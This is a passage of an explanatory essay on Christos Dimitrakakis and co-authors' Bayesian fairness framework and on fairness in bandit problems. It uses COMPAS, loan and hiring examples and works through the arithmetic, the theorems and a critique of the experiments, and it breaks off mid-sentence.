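# Christos Dimitrakakis on Bayesian fairness and fairness in sequential decisions

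## Fairness criteria and the problem of an unknown model

Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine learning that studies whether decisions based on statistical models treat people fairly, and how to define fair treatment mathematically. Most of its definitions assume that the decision maker knows the relevant probabilities, such as how likely a borrower with a given record is to repay. Christos Dimitrakakis, a machine learning researcher at the University of Neuchâtel, and several co-authors have argued that a decision maker who does not know these probabilities must account for that uncertainty when trying to be fair. They call this approach Bayesian fairness, after the school of statistics that expresses uncertainty as probabilities and updates them as data come in.

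The argument comes from two papers. Dimitrakakis, Yang Liu of the University of California, Santa Cruz, David Parkes of Harvard and Goran Radanovic, then also at Harvard, posted the first version of one on 31 May 2017 as *Subjective fairness: Fairness is in the eye of the beholder* (Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2017). After two revisions, they presented it at AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, as *Bayesian Fairness* (Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The same four wrote the other paper, *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, with Debmalya Mandal (Liu, Radanovic and colleagues, 2017). *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits* addresses bandit problems, in which one chooses repeatedly among options and learns what an option yields only by choosing it. It cites the companion paper under its first title and borrows its idea of a "subjective" fairness relative to the decision maker's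 beliefs.

The bandit paper's acknowledgements list the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, among the funders. Kumar (2016) reported in *AI Researcher David Parkes* that the institute had recommended $200,000 for a project by Parkes on incentives in systems of many AIs. Bandit problems were one of that project's two concrete topics, so the money probably came from this grant, though the acknowledgements do not identify it.

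### Balance, calibration and the COMPAS dispute

Suppose a bank is deciding whether to approve a loan. It observes features x of the applicant, such as income and employment, and takes an action a, either approving or refusing the loan. The outcome y is whether the applicant would repay on time. The utility u(y, a) is the value to the bank of each combination of outcome and action. For example, the bank earns interest on a repaid loan and loses the principal on a default. A decision rule, or policy, π(a | x) gives the probability of each action given the features. The applicant also has a sensitive attribute z, such as race or sex, on which the decision should not improperly depend.

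In the setting of *Bayesian Fairness*, the bank does not observe z directly, and the rule that maximises its expected utility does not use z directly either. The rule can still be unfair, because features such as job history can correlate with race or sex. A bank that decides on job history alone may then refuse far more good borrowers in one group than in another.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues work with two criteria from earlier research, both of them statements of conditional independence. Balance, which they adapt from Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, holds when

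P(a | y, z) = P(a | y).

Among people with the same true outcome, decisions do not depend on the sensitive attribute. Applicants who would repay get loans at the same rate in every group, and so do applicants who would default. Calibration, which they adapt from Alexandra Chouldechova, swaps the roles of action and outcome:

P(y | a, z) = P(y | a).

Among people who received the same decision, true outcomes do not depend on the sensitive attribute. An approved applicant is as likely to repay in one group as in another. (The "calibrated fairness" of the bandit paper is a separate idea, despite the name.)

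The two criteria came into public conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, although an arrest is not quite the same as a crime. The analysis covered 7,214 defendants whose records covered a long enough period, and it treated any score above "low" as a flag. By this measure, the scores clearly failed the balance criterion. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants were flagged. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants had a low score.

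In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, the maker of COMPAS, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its defence rested on "predictive parity", which is close to calibration and requires that a flag indicate the same risk whoever receives it. ProPublica's counts roughly support this defence, since 63% of flagged black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. ProPublica replied that such figures suit the score's customers, mainly judges, but that things look very different to defendants wrongly classed as future criminals. This describes the disagreement fairly, because a judge wants to know what a flag predicts, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway.

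According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a mistake over cut-off dates in ProPublica's data inflated the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it barely changes the two error rates, so the finding about balance stands, but it does change the share of flagged people who reoffend, which Northpointe's side relies on. Dimitrakakis and colleagues later ran experiments on 7,214 COMPAS records, the same number as in ProPublica's table, so their data very likely contain the same mistake.

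To see whether a better score could have satisfied both sides, suppose that half the people in one group and a fifth of those in another will reoffend. A rule flags 80% of reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so balance holds exactly.

| Per 1,000 people | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a flag | 400 | 160 |
| Others with a flag | 100 | 160 |
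| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |
| Share of unflagged people who reoffend | 20% | 6% |

Calibration fails in both of the last two rows. A flag is four times as likely for a reoffender as for anyone else, so it multiplies the odds of reoffending by four. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1 in group one, and from 1 to 4 to 1 to 1 in group two. Balance requires the same multiplier for both groups, so groups that start from different odds must end at different odds.

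Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove the general version in a few lines. If both criteria hold, then for every pairing of decision and outcome, each group must make up the same share of people who got that decision as of people with that outcome. Each group must then make up the same share of reoffenders as of non-reoffenders, so the groups must reoffend at equal rates. The theorem allows exceptions when the rates are equal, or when some combination of decision and outcome never occurs, as with a perfect rule. Eliminating only one kind of error is not enough to satisfy both criteria. If the rule in the table stopped flagging people who would not reoffend, every flag would be correct in both groups, but 17% of unflagged people in group one would reoffend, compared with 5% in group two. In ProPublica's counts, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so no fallible score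 of this kind could have met both criteria on those data.

Since one has to choose between the two criteria, Dimitrakakis and colleagues choose balance, because a lottery that ignores the features is balanced whatever the true probabilities are. A decision maker who knows very little can therefore always fall back on it. Calibration has no such fallback. If flags were assigned by lottery in the example above, half the flagged people in group one would reoffend, compared with a fifth in group two. This practical argument does not settle the moral dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe.

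### Belief, posterior and marginal model

The table above takes its percentages as given. A real bank or court has to estimate them, sometimes from a handful of cases.

Suppose the bank approves applicants who have steady jobs and refuses the rest. Balance holds if, among people who would repay, the share with steady jobs is the same in both groups. The bank has long records for the larger group and knows that the share is 60%. For the smaller group it has three repaid loans, made when it lent to everybody, and two of the borrowers had steady jobs.

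To keep the arithmetic short, we assume only three possible models, in which the smaller group's true share is 40%, 60% or 80%. The bank's prior, its belief before looking at the loans, gives each model a probability of one third. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing exactly two steady jobs in three is 3p²(1 − p), which is 29%, 43% and 38% for the three models. Rescaling these chances to add up to 100% gives 26%, 39% and 35%. This is the posterior, the bank's belief after seeing the data. The marginal model is the average of the models weighted by the posterior, which here is 0.26 × 40% + 0.39 × 60% + 0.35 × 80%, or about 62%.

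If the bank sees 300 repaid loans instead of three, 200 of them from people with steady jobs, it puts practically all its belief on the 60% model. The marginal model's average falls only from 62% to 60%, although the bank has gone from near ignorance to near certainty.

The restriction to three values is only for convenience. In *Fairness*, a lecture at the University of Oslo on 3 October 2019, Dimitrakakis (2019) gave the standard method for a share that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The method starts with two small numbers, α and β, and adds one to α for each success and one to β for each failure. The predicted probability of success in the next case is then α / (α + β). If both numbers start at one half, two successes in three cases give 2.5 / 4, or 62.5%.

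### Why the authors count uncertainty

The first of the two reasons in *Bayesian Fairness* is that fairness criteria refer to a true model, which nobody knows. A bank that checks its rule against the marginal model will find almost perfect balance, with 62% of good borrowers approved in the smaller group and 60% in the larger. But the bank's own beliefs imply a 61% chance that the true gap is 20 percentage points in one direction or the other. If the true approval rate for good borrowers in the smaller group is 40%, the bank turns away 60% of them, compared with 40% in the larger group. If the rate is 80%, the rule favours the smaller group by 20 points. These opposite gaps nearly cancel when the models are averaged before balance is measured. Bayesian balance, which the paper proposes instead, measures the deviation from balance under each model and then averages the deviations.

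Dimitrakakis and colleagues hold that whether a rule is fair depends on the true model, and that the decision maker's information determines how best to pursue fairness. Fairness is therefore not a matter of opinion in their account, although the 2017 subtitle suggests it is. For example, a bank that reasons flawlessly from data on only three loans may still turn out, years later, to have been unfair.

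Their second reason is that decisions determine which data arrive later. A bank learns whether a loan gets repaid only if it makes the loan. Once the bank in the example lends only to people with steady jobs, every further repaid loan comes from a person with a steady job. Suppose it sees twenty of these in the smaller group and treats them as a representative sample. The simple count then goes from 2.5 / 4 to 22.5 / 24, and the bank becomes convinced that 94% of good borrowers in the group have steady jobs and that its rule turns away almost nobody who deserves a loan. If the bank accounted for how its rule had selected the data, it would see that it had learned nothing from the twenty loans about the people it refused. It would then have a reason to lend to some of them, partly to find out whether they repay. The same problem arises with bail, because a court cannot observe whether a detained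 defendant would have reoffended. The project page *Bayesian fairness* uses the phrase "intertemporal notion of fairness" for one that takes account of how today's decisions affect what the decision maker can know later.

Dimitrakakis's Oslo lecture opens with a puzzle about admissions. One student has a grade of 4 out of 5 from Gota high school, and another has 5 out of 5 from Vasa. Dimitrakakis then adds that 70% of admitted Gota graduates with a 4 or better finish their degree, compared with 50% of admitted Vasa graduates with a 5. On merit, the student with the lower grade now seems the better choice. But he points out that nobody knows how either student will do. The three possible responses he offers are to admit everybody, admit at random, or predict each student's performance.

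There are two kinds of ignorance here. Even if 70% and 50% were exact, an individual's result would remain uncertain, however many past students were counted. The percentages are also unreliable, because the Gota figure mixes students who had a 4 with students who had a 5, and both figures cover only people the university chose to admit.

One of the lecture's closing questions, which the slides leave open, is whether more data makes fairness easier to achieve. For the bank, 300 representative loans instead of three would settle the share at 60%, but loans to people with steady jobs would not, however many there were. The conflict between balance and calibration would remain in either case, since it arises even when every probability is known. More data can also cast doubt on a conclusion that seemed clear. In another of the lecture's examples, six schools admitted 45% of men and 38% of women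 overall, but women had the higher rate at four of the six, including the first, where it was 82% against 62% for men. The women had applied more heavily to schools that rejected most applicants. The totals alone look like bias against women, but someone with the full table still has to decide whether the choice of school explains the gap or is part of the problem.

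## Bayesian fairness: averaging unfairness over every plausible model

A bank that does not know which model of its applicants is true still has to choose a decision rule. Dimitrakakis and colleagues propose the rule π that maximises

(1 − λ) × expected utility − λ × expected unfairness,

where both expectations are averages over the possible models, weighted by the bank's belief β. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of fairness. At λ = 0 only profit matters, and at λ = 1 only fairness does. Nothing in the theory fixes λ, so the bank has to choose it. Unfairness here has a price but no upper limit, which means that a large enough profit can outweigh it. One could instead cap the expected unfairness and maximise profit under the cap, but the authors leave that version aside.

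### Averaging before or after measuring

Under a single model θ, unfairness is the rule's deviation from balance:

Σ_{a,y,z} | Σ_x π(a | x) [P_θ(x, z | y) − P_θ(x | y) P_θ(z | y)] |^p

Among people with the same true outcome y, the square bracket compares how often features x and group z occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Multiplying by π(a | x) and summing over x gives the term between the vertical bars. This term is the group's share of the people with outcome y, times the gap between the group's rate of receiving action a and the rate for everyone with that outcome. Setting p = 1 adds up the sizes of these terms, while p = 2 squares them first, so large gaps count for more.

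A rule is (α, p)-Bayes-balanced if the average of this quantity over the bank's belief is at most α^p. Marginal balance computes the quantity only for the marginal model. This is similar to estimating a model and treating it as the truth, which is how Dimitrakakis and colleagues classify the "equality of opportunity" method of Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro.

Suppose two groups are equally numerous among applicants who would repay, and the bank considers two models equally likely. Under one, its rule accepts 70% of the good borrowers in group one and 30% of those in group two. Under the other, the figures are reversed. The marginal model gives 50% for both groups, so marginal balance is perfect. But under either model, each group's rate is 20 points away from the overall rate of 50%. Weighting each difference by one half and summing over the two groups and two actions gives a total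 of 40 points under each model, so the average is also 40. The bank can be sure that it is treating one group badly, even though it does not know which.

Expected utility avoids this problem because it is a plain average, so it is the same whether the bank averages the models before or after calculating utility. The two approaches therefore differ only in the fairness term, where the absolute value prevents opposite gaps from cancelling, and they choose the same rule when λ = 0.

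A rule can also fail marginal balance even though it is balanced under every plausible model, a case the paper does not discuss. Suppose that under one model, group one makes up 90% of good borrowers and the rule accepts 80% of good borrowers in both groups. Under another, equally likely model, group one makes up 10% and the rule accepts 20% in both groups. The rule is balanced under each model, but in the averaged model it accepts 74% of good borrowers in group one and 26% in group two, because group one makes up most of the good borrowers under the model with the higher acceptance rate.

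Both measures have the drawback of weighting each group by its size. If group one were only 10% of good borrowers, the same 40-point gap would contribute about 14 points instead of 40. A small minority therefore gets the least protection, and the bank usually has the least data on it too. Comparing the groups' rates without the weights would avoid this drawback.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues remark that a more uncertain decision maker will need a more random rule. Suppose the bank in the 70% and 30% example follows its rule for a share w of applicants and tosses a coin for the rest. The gap shrinks to 40w points under either model. Suppose also that the full rule gets ten more decisions in a hundred right than the coin, and is already balanced among applicants who would default. With p = 2, the unfairness is 0.04w². At λ = 0.75 the bank then maximises 0.025w − 0.03w², and the best w is about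 0.42, which leaves 58% of applicants to the coin. A bank that relied on marginal balance would instead follow its rule for everybody. If more data narrowed the possible gap to 20 points in either direction, the unfairness would fall to 0.01w², and the first bank would also do best to follow its rule for everybody.

### When only a lottery is balanced under every model

A lottery guarantees exact balance under every possible model, and Theorem 1 of the paper shows that it may be the only rule that does, even when each model alone would allow a useful balanced rule.

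The supplement illustrates this with four feature values and gives the probabilities for three of them. The fourth follows because the probabilities must add up to one. The table shows a version with round numbers for people who share the same true outcome.

| Share of people with each feature value | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, under all models | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
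| The group, under model A | 15% | 35% | 35% | 15% |
| The group, under model B | 35% | 15% | 35% | 15% |
| The group, under model C | 15% | 15% | 35% | 35% |

Suppose the bank accepts only people with values 1 and 2, which is 50% of everyone. Under models A and B, it also accepts 50% of the group, so the rule is balanced under those models. Under model C, it accepts only 30% of the group. Accepting values 1 and 3 instead would be balanced under model C but not under model B, where the bank would accept 70% of the group.

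No compromise between such rules works for all the models. Balance under both A and B requires the bank to accept applicants with value 1 at the same rate as those with value 2, and applicants with value 3 at the same rate as those with value 4. Balance under C then requires these two rates to be equal, so every applicant must have the same chance of acceptance, whatever their features.

If the bank gives models A, B and C probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, accepting values 1 and 2 leaves the group an expected 2 points below the overall rate, because there is a 10% chance of a 20-point shortfall. Under the Bayesian objective, the bank can weigh the expected shortfall against the profit from using the features. Advocates of worst-case fairness would consider the possible 20-point shortfall instead.

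The difficulty also arises outside contrived examples. Most of the paper's experiments use a prior that rules out no combination of probabilities, so no finite amount of data can rule one out either. If exact balance were required under every possible model, a decision maker with such a prior would have to decide by lottery forever. Averaging gives unlikely models less weight as evidence accumulates.

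### What an accurate belief guarantees

Fairness depends on the true model, so a low average over believed models is worth little unless the belief is close to the truth. Theorem 2 addresses this. It calls a belief (ε, δ)-accurate if, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model drawn from it has every P(x | y, z) and every P(x | y) within ε of the true value. Suppose a rule deviates from balance by at most α, with p = 1, on either the Bayesian or the marginal measure. According to the theorem, its deviation under the true model is then at most

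α + 2 |A| |Z| |Y| (ε + δ),

where |A|, |Z| and |Y| are the numbers of actions, groups and outcomes.

The theorem is false as stated. The accuracy condition applies to each feature value separately, and small errors can add up over many values. Consider a counterexample that is not from the paper. Suppose there are 1,000 feature values and two equally large groups. The bank is certain that both groups are spread evenly over all the values, so each value has probability 0.001. In fact, everyone in group one has one of the first 500 values, each with probability 0.002, and everyone in group two has one of the last 500. No single probability is wrong by more than 0.001, so the belief is (0.001, 0)-accurate.

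Suppose the bank accepts everyone with one of the first 500 values. It believes it accepts half of each group, so α = 0. With two actions, two groups and two outcomes, the theorem limits the true deviation to 0.016. But the bank actually accepts all of group one and none of group two, so the true deviation is 2, the largest possible with two equal groups and two outcomes.

In their proof, Dimitrakakis and colleagues replace the true model with a nearby one inside a sum over all feature values x, but they add the 2ε error only once. The natural fix is to require that the errors summed over x stay below ε. With three or more groups, we must also bound the error in each group's share of the people with a given outcome. Otherwise a bank could accept everyone in group one and nobody in group two, yet compute almost no deviation because it wrongly believed that nearly all applicants belonged to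 a third group with a 50% acceptance rate. With both changes, the stated bound holds for Bayesian balance.

The theorem's general conclusion still holds after the repair. If the number of feature values is fixed and the data are representative, the summed errors shrink towards zero as data come in, but reaching a given guarantee takes more data than the original formula suggests. With 141 feature values, the number in the paper's COMPAS experiment, errors of ε in single probabilities can shift a group's acceptance rate by as much as 70ε.

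Even a correct version of the theorem would not favour Bayesian balance over marginal balance, because it would give the same guarantee for both once the belief is accurate. The bank also cannot check whether its belief is accurate without knowing the true model. The case for the Bayesian measure therefore depends on how it performs while data are scarce.

### Computing a rule

The algorithm starts with a table of the probability of each action for each combination of features. It improves the table by gradient steps, which are small changes in the direction that raises the objective fastest. Because the objective is an average over infinitely many models, it draws 16 models from the posterior and computes the steps from those. Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that 16 were enough for stable results. The marginal version takes the same kind of steps using only the marginal model.

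Each step combines a utility term and a fairness term. The utility term raises the probability of whichever action has the higher expected utility for the given features. The fairness term reduces the gaps between groups. If good borrowers in one group get too few loans under a sampled model, it raises the chance of approval for features that are more common among them than among good borrowers in general, and lowers it for features that are less common. With p = 2, the correction is proportional to the gap. When the gap favours one group under some sampled models and the other group under the rest, shifting approvals towards either group widens the gap under some of them. Relying less on the features reduces the gap under all of them, so the rule becomes more random. The program uses the groups only to compute these corrections, and the finished rule needs only an applicant's features.

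A plain gradient step can produce a "probability" below 0 or above 1, which the program must move back into range. The supplement therefore also gives formulas for a softmax rule, which turns unrestricted numbers into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

With one sampled model instead of 16, the method is close to Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random from the belief and acts as if it were true. The resulting decision rule can be badly unbalanced under every other model, so the larger sample matters for fairness in each round.

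### Experiments with fixed data

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data and on COMPAS records. In both cases the decision maker learned every person's outcome and group, regardless of its decision, though a further experiment hid some outcomes. Utility was the rate of correct predictions, so a false alarm counted as much as a missed reoffender.

The artificial problem had eight feature values, two groups, two outcomes and two actions. The decision maker began with eight candidate models, one of them true, and considered them all equally likely. It then saw 100 observations, enough to identify the true model almost with certainty. Dimitrakakis and his coauthors repeated this ten times with new random models and tried λ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The two rules achieved about the same utility throughout, but the Bayesian rule was less unfair while data were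 scarce. At λ = 0.5, the marginal rule at first got worse as data arrived, and only later matched the Bayesian rule.

The COMPAS experiment used the first 6,000 records for training and the remaining 1,214 for testing. It reduced six attributes, concerning age and prior convictions, to 141 distinct combinations. Sex and race together gave 12 groups. The two rules did equally well at λ = 0 because their objectives are then identical. Once fairness had some weight, the Bayesian rule did better.

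The size of the improvement is hard to judge because the paper presents the results as curves, without a table of numbers. The comparison means little at λ = 1, where utility no longer counts. A lottery would be perfectly balanced without using any data, so neither rule could beat it, but the paper does not include one in the comparison. The intermediate values of λ are more informative because a rule has to use the features to do well there.

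The COMPAS test set is also rather small, as Dimitrakakis and his coauthors acknowledge in a footnote. Twelve groups and two outcomes make 24 cells, with about 50 people in each on average and far fewer in the smallest groups. When the true rate is 50%, the rate in a sample of 50 is typically off by about 7 percentage points, so even a perfectly balanced rule would seem to treat the groups differently. But the noise may not affect both rules equally. A lottery shows a deviation of exactly zero on any test set, because the calculation uses the rule's probabilities and not the results of actual draws. The closer a rule is to a lottery, the less noise it picks up. If the Bayesian rule was the more random of the two, as the theory predicts, part of its measured advantage could come from the small test set. The artificial experiment avoids this problem because the researchers could compute balance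 from the true model.

The artificial experiment was also easier because the true model was always among the candidates. Neither experiment tested a seriously mistaken prior. Suppose a bank starts nearly certain that good borrowers in both groups have steady jobs equally often. Almost every model it considers will then show balance, and the Bayesian average will be as reassuring as the marginal one until a lot of data overturns the prior. The Bayesian approach protects against uncertainty that the decision maker has included in the prior, and the experiments tested only that kind of uncertainty.

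### Bootstrapping and continuous features

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (2026) calls Bayesian methods "still rare" in this field and lists five examples, including *Bayesian Fairness*. In 2023, Dimitrakakis returned to the framework with three co-authors to remove two restrictions of the original algorithm, which needed a posterior that could be calculated exactly and features with a finite number of values.

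In *Approximate Inference for the Bayesian Fairness Framework*, Athanasopoulos, Belfrage and colleagues replace the posterior with the bootstrap. They draw a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, fit a model to it, and repeat. The spread of the fitted models stands in for the posterior. Of the bank's three repaid loans from the smaller group, two went to people with steady jobs. A resample of three has a 30% chance of containing three borrowers with steady jobs, a 44% chance of two, a 22% chance of one and a 4% chance of none. This reflects the bank's ignorance reasonably well. But if all three borrowers had had steady jobs, every resample would contain only borrowers with steady jobs, and the bank would appear certain after just three loans. The bootstrap can badly understate uncertainty in very small groups, which are the ones Bayesian fairness should help most.

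For continuous features such as exact age, one cannot add up over all possible values of x. Athanasopoulos and colleagues take an average over the people in the data instead:

(1/N) Σ_i π(a | x_i) [P_θ(z | x_i, y) − P_θ(z | y)] P_θ(y | x_i) / P_θ(y)

By Bayes' rule, this estimates the same deviation as before, but without requiring a model of how the features are distributed. It requires only a model that predicts a person's outcome from the features and another that predicts the person's group from the features and the outcome. In the paper, both models and the decision rule are logistic regressions.

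They tested the method on the same 7,214 COMPAS records, again using 6,000 for training, but reshuffled the data 50 times, whereas the 2019 experiment used a single split. They trained in 12 stages, adding 500 cases at each. Each stage used 16 models and 1,500 gradient steps. The objective gave utility and unfairness equal weight, equivalent to λ = 0.5 in the 2019 formula.

The Bayesian and bootstrap rules were less unfair than the marginal rule, scored better on the combined objective, and varied less between reshuffles. With discrete features, the exact posterior was available for comparison, and the bootstrap came close to it. With continuous features, the advantage was clearest in the early steps, as one would expect if it came from accounting for uncertainty.

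With discrete features, however, the advantage stayed constant up to 6,000 cases. A likely reason is that 6,000 cases are still few for such a detailed model. If the features had about as many combinations as in 2019, there were about 1,700 pairings of features and group, averaging three or four cases each. The small test set may also have contributed, since reshuffling does not enlarge it.

There is more reason for caution about the continuous results than the discrete ones. Belfrage and Berg Marklund, two of Athanasopoulos's co-authors, had attempted the same extension in their master's thesis, *Bayesian fairness* (2020), which Dimitrakakis supervised. They reported promising results for resampling with discrete data, but the continuous version "did not work". Athanasopoulos and colleagues do not explain what changed over the next three years, but they published their code, so others can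 check the later result.

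## Bandit problems: favouring the better group or choosing in proportion to its chances

In most of the experiments described so far, the decision maker learned every person's outcome, whatever it had decided, but an employer learns only about the people it hires. Suppose a firm hires one person at a time from one of k groups, such as the graduates of k different schools, and does not know how good each group's candidates are. This is a bandit problem, named after casino slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Each group is an arm, and the quality of the person hired is the reward.

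The firm has to divide its hires between groups that have done well so far and groups it knows little about. *Survey on Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Gajane, Saxena and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Li and colleagues of 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company. A bandit algorithm that explored unfamiliar kinds of applicants raised the share of interviewees who were hired and more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected. Conventional prediction from past data also raised the hiring rate but selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants.

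The usual measure of a bandit algorithm is its regret, the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the arm with the highest average reward. We call this ordinary regret, to distinguish it from the fairness regret defined below.

### Never favouring a worse group

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, were the first to study fairness in this setting. They require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round t and for every pair of arms i and j,

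π_t(i) > π_t(j) only if μ_i > μ_j,

where π_t(i) is the probability of choosing arm i and μ_i is its average reward. This is meritocratic fairness: an arm with a lower expected reward never gets a better chance than one with a higher expected reward.

There is a good case for this rule. Once the firm knows the averages, it loses nothing by following the rule, since always hiring from the best group satisfies it. The rule does not require an outside judge of which candidates are similar. It also applies while the firm is still learning, when an ordinary algorithm might stop hiring from a good group after a few unlucky hires. In the version for individual applications, Joseph and colleagues compare the applicants' own expected rewards, so a low group average does not count against a strong applicant. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) extends the idea to individuals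 without dividing them into groups.

The firm does not know the averages at the start. The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues keeps a confidence interval for each group, a range that very probably contains its true average. Suppose the intervals are 0.50 to 0.70 for group A, 0.65 to 0.80 for group B and 0.75 to 0.90 for group C. A and B might be equally good, and so might B and C, so the firm must give each pair equal chances of being chosen. A and C must then have equal chances too, although C is almost certainly better. The overlapping intervals form a chain, and the firm must choose among the three groups at random until more data narrow the intervals enough to separate them. Once a group drops out of the chain that contains the highest interval, the algorithm never chooses it again.

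This caution makes learning much slower when there are many groups. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs about k³ rounds before its average regret becomes small, compared with about k for an ordinary algorithm. With ten groups, that is 1,000 rounds instead of ten.

Joseph and colleagues prove that no algorithm satisfying their rule can avoid a dependence on k³. In their proof, quality levels are spaced 1/(3k) apart, and a coin toss places each group at one of two neighbouring levels, so adjacent groups tie with probability one quarter. The firm needs about k² hires from a group to tell which level it is at. Until then it must treat all k groups alike, so it needs about k³ hires in total. For individual applications, the number of rounds needed depends on how features relate to quality. It stays moderate if quality is a weighted sum of the features, but can grow exponentially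 with the number of features if an applicant is good only when several unknown conditions all hold.

### Two objections and two definitions

Liu and colleagues object that meritocratic fairness allows a firm to always hire from one group if that group is slightly better on average. Suppose quality follows a bell curve in two groups, with averages of 51 and 50 and a standard deviation of 10 in both. If the firm draws one candidate from each group, the candidate from the second group is better 47% of the time, but the firm may still hire from the first group every time.

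They also object that the rule allows a lottery when one group is far better than another. The definition does allow this, but the objection is less damaging than the first, because a permanent lottery would fail the separate regret bound that Joseph and colleagues prove for their algorithm. The first objection also has a limit, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If applications fully reveal each candidate's quality, the firm can compare individuals and the group averages no longer matter.

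Their first proposal, smooth fairness, adapts the principle of Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that similar individuals deserve similar treatment. The "individuals" here are the arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every pair of arms, an algorithm must satisfy

D(π_t(i), π_t(j)) ≤ ε₁ D(r_i, r_j) + ε₂,

where r_i is the distribution of arm i's rewards and D measures the difference between two distributions. Most of the paper uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If hires either succeed or fail, this is simply the difference in success rates. With rates of 70% and 50%, ε₁ = 2 and ε₂ = 0, the two selection probabilities may differ by at most 40 points, so the firm cannot go beyond 70 to 30.

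The choice of D strongly affects what the condition permits. If one arm always pays 1.00 and another always pays 0.99, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum, so the condition permits any choice between them. Under a Wasserstein distance, which depends on how far apart the rewards are, the two arms would be nearly identical.

Smooth fairness also permits a firm to favour the worse group slightly. Zhang and Liu (2020), in *Fairness in Learning-Based Sequential Decision Algorithms*, call it weaker than meritocratic fairness for this reason. Liu and colleagues saw the problem themselves and added calibrated fairness, which requires

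π_t(i) = P*(i), the probability that arm i would give the highest reward in that round,

with ties split at random. With success rates of 70% and 50%, the first group's candidate does better 35% of the time, the second group's 15% of the time, and they tie in the other 50%. The firm must therefore choose the groups 60% and 40% of the time.

A firm that is still learning cannot match these probabilities exactly. Fairness regret adds up the shortfalls over T rounds:

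R = Σ_t E[ Σ_i max(P*(i) − π_t(i), 0) ].

### What calibrated fairness costs

In the paper's example with two arms, arm 1 always gives a reward of 1. Arm 2 gives 2 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 0.8. Because arm 2 gives the higher reward 40% of the time, calibrated fairness requires choosing it 40% of the time and arm 1 the other 60%. The average reward is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 per round. Always choosing arm 1 would raise the average to 1 and satisfy meritocratic fairness, but would add 0.4 to the fairness regret in every round.

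The calibrated rule therefore gives up 80 units of reward over 1,000 rounds and 800 over 10,000. Its ordinary regret grows in proportion to time even if the firm knows both distributions perfectly, so better learning cannot remove the loss. Any algorithm whose average ordinary regret approaches zero must eventually choose arm 1 nearly always, and its fairness regret then grows by about 0.4 a round.

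The calibrated rule also finds the better candidate less often. Always choosing arm 1 is right 60% of the time, while a 60/40 lottery is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, because the draw doesn't depend on how good that day's candidates are. But the lottery gives an excellent candidate from the second group a 40% chance of getting the job instead of none. Whether this is worth the lost reward depends on how much one values having a chance.

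Calibrated fairness is harder to defend if the example changes slightly. Suppose arm 2 gives a reward of 1.01 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. Its average reward is only 0.606, but calibrated fairness requires choosing it 60% of the time, which gives an average of 0.76 a round. The rule considers only the chance of winning, so winning by 0.01 counts as much as losing by 1. Meritocratic fairness forbids this, because the arm with the lower average is chosen more often. Liu and colleagues write that their rule selects better arms significantly more often, but that is false here if "better" means a higher average.

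The conflict cannot arise when every reward is either 0 or 1. One arm can then beat the other only by 1, so the arm with the higher success rate is also more likely to give the higher reward. The paper's main theorem covers only this case, so it does not apply to the paper's example, where rewards can be 0, 1 or 2.

### Learning the right probabilities

The algorithm is a variation on Thompson sampling. It forms its belief about each group by the counting method from Dimitrakakis's Oslo lecture, with both counts starting at one half. In each round it

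1. draws a possible success rate for each group from its belief, a beta distribution based on the two counts;
2. draws a simulated success or failure for each group, using that rate;
3. hires from a group with a simulated success, or from any group if all have failed, breaking ties by lot;
4. observes the real hire and updates the counts.

Ordinary Thompson sampling omits the second step and hires from the group with the highest simulated rate. With true rates of 70% and 50%, it would eventually hire almost only from the first group. The extra draw in the second step keeps the split near 60/40. Liu and colleagues call the version with this draw stochastic-dominance Thompson sampling.

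Suppose group A has 7 successes and 3 failures, and group B has one of each. The chance of a simulated success is 7.5/11, or 68%, for A and 50% for B, so the firm hires from A 59% of the time. These probabilities would be the same if B had 100 successes and 100 failures, because drawing a rate and then an outcome is equivalent to drawing the outcome from the marginal model. The firm's uncertainty about B's success rate therefore doesn't affect the choice.

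This matters for the paper's guarantee of "subjective" smooth fairness, which measures how similar two groups are according to the decision maker's current belief. The algorithm satisfies it in every round, with ε₁ = 2 and no slack. For rewards of 0 or 1, ε₁ = 1 would also be enough, because the gap between two groups' selection probabilities never exceeds the gap between their estimated success rates. But the definition compares marginal reward distributions, so it averages the models before measuring similarity. *Bayesian Fairness* criticises averaging first when the goal is balance.

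To guarantee fairness with respect to the true distributions, Liu and colleagues add an initial phase of uniform exploration. The firm chooses among all groups by lottery until it has hired more than

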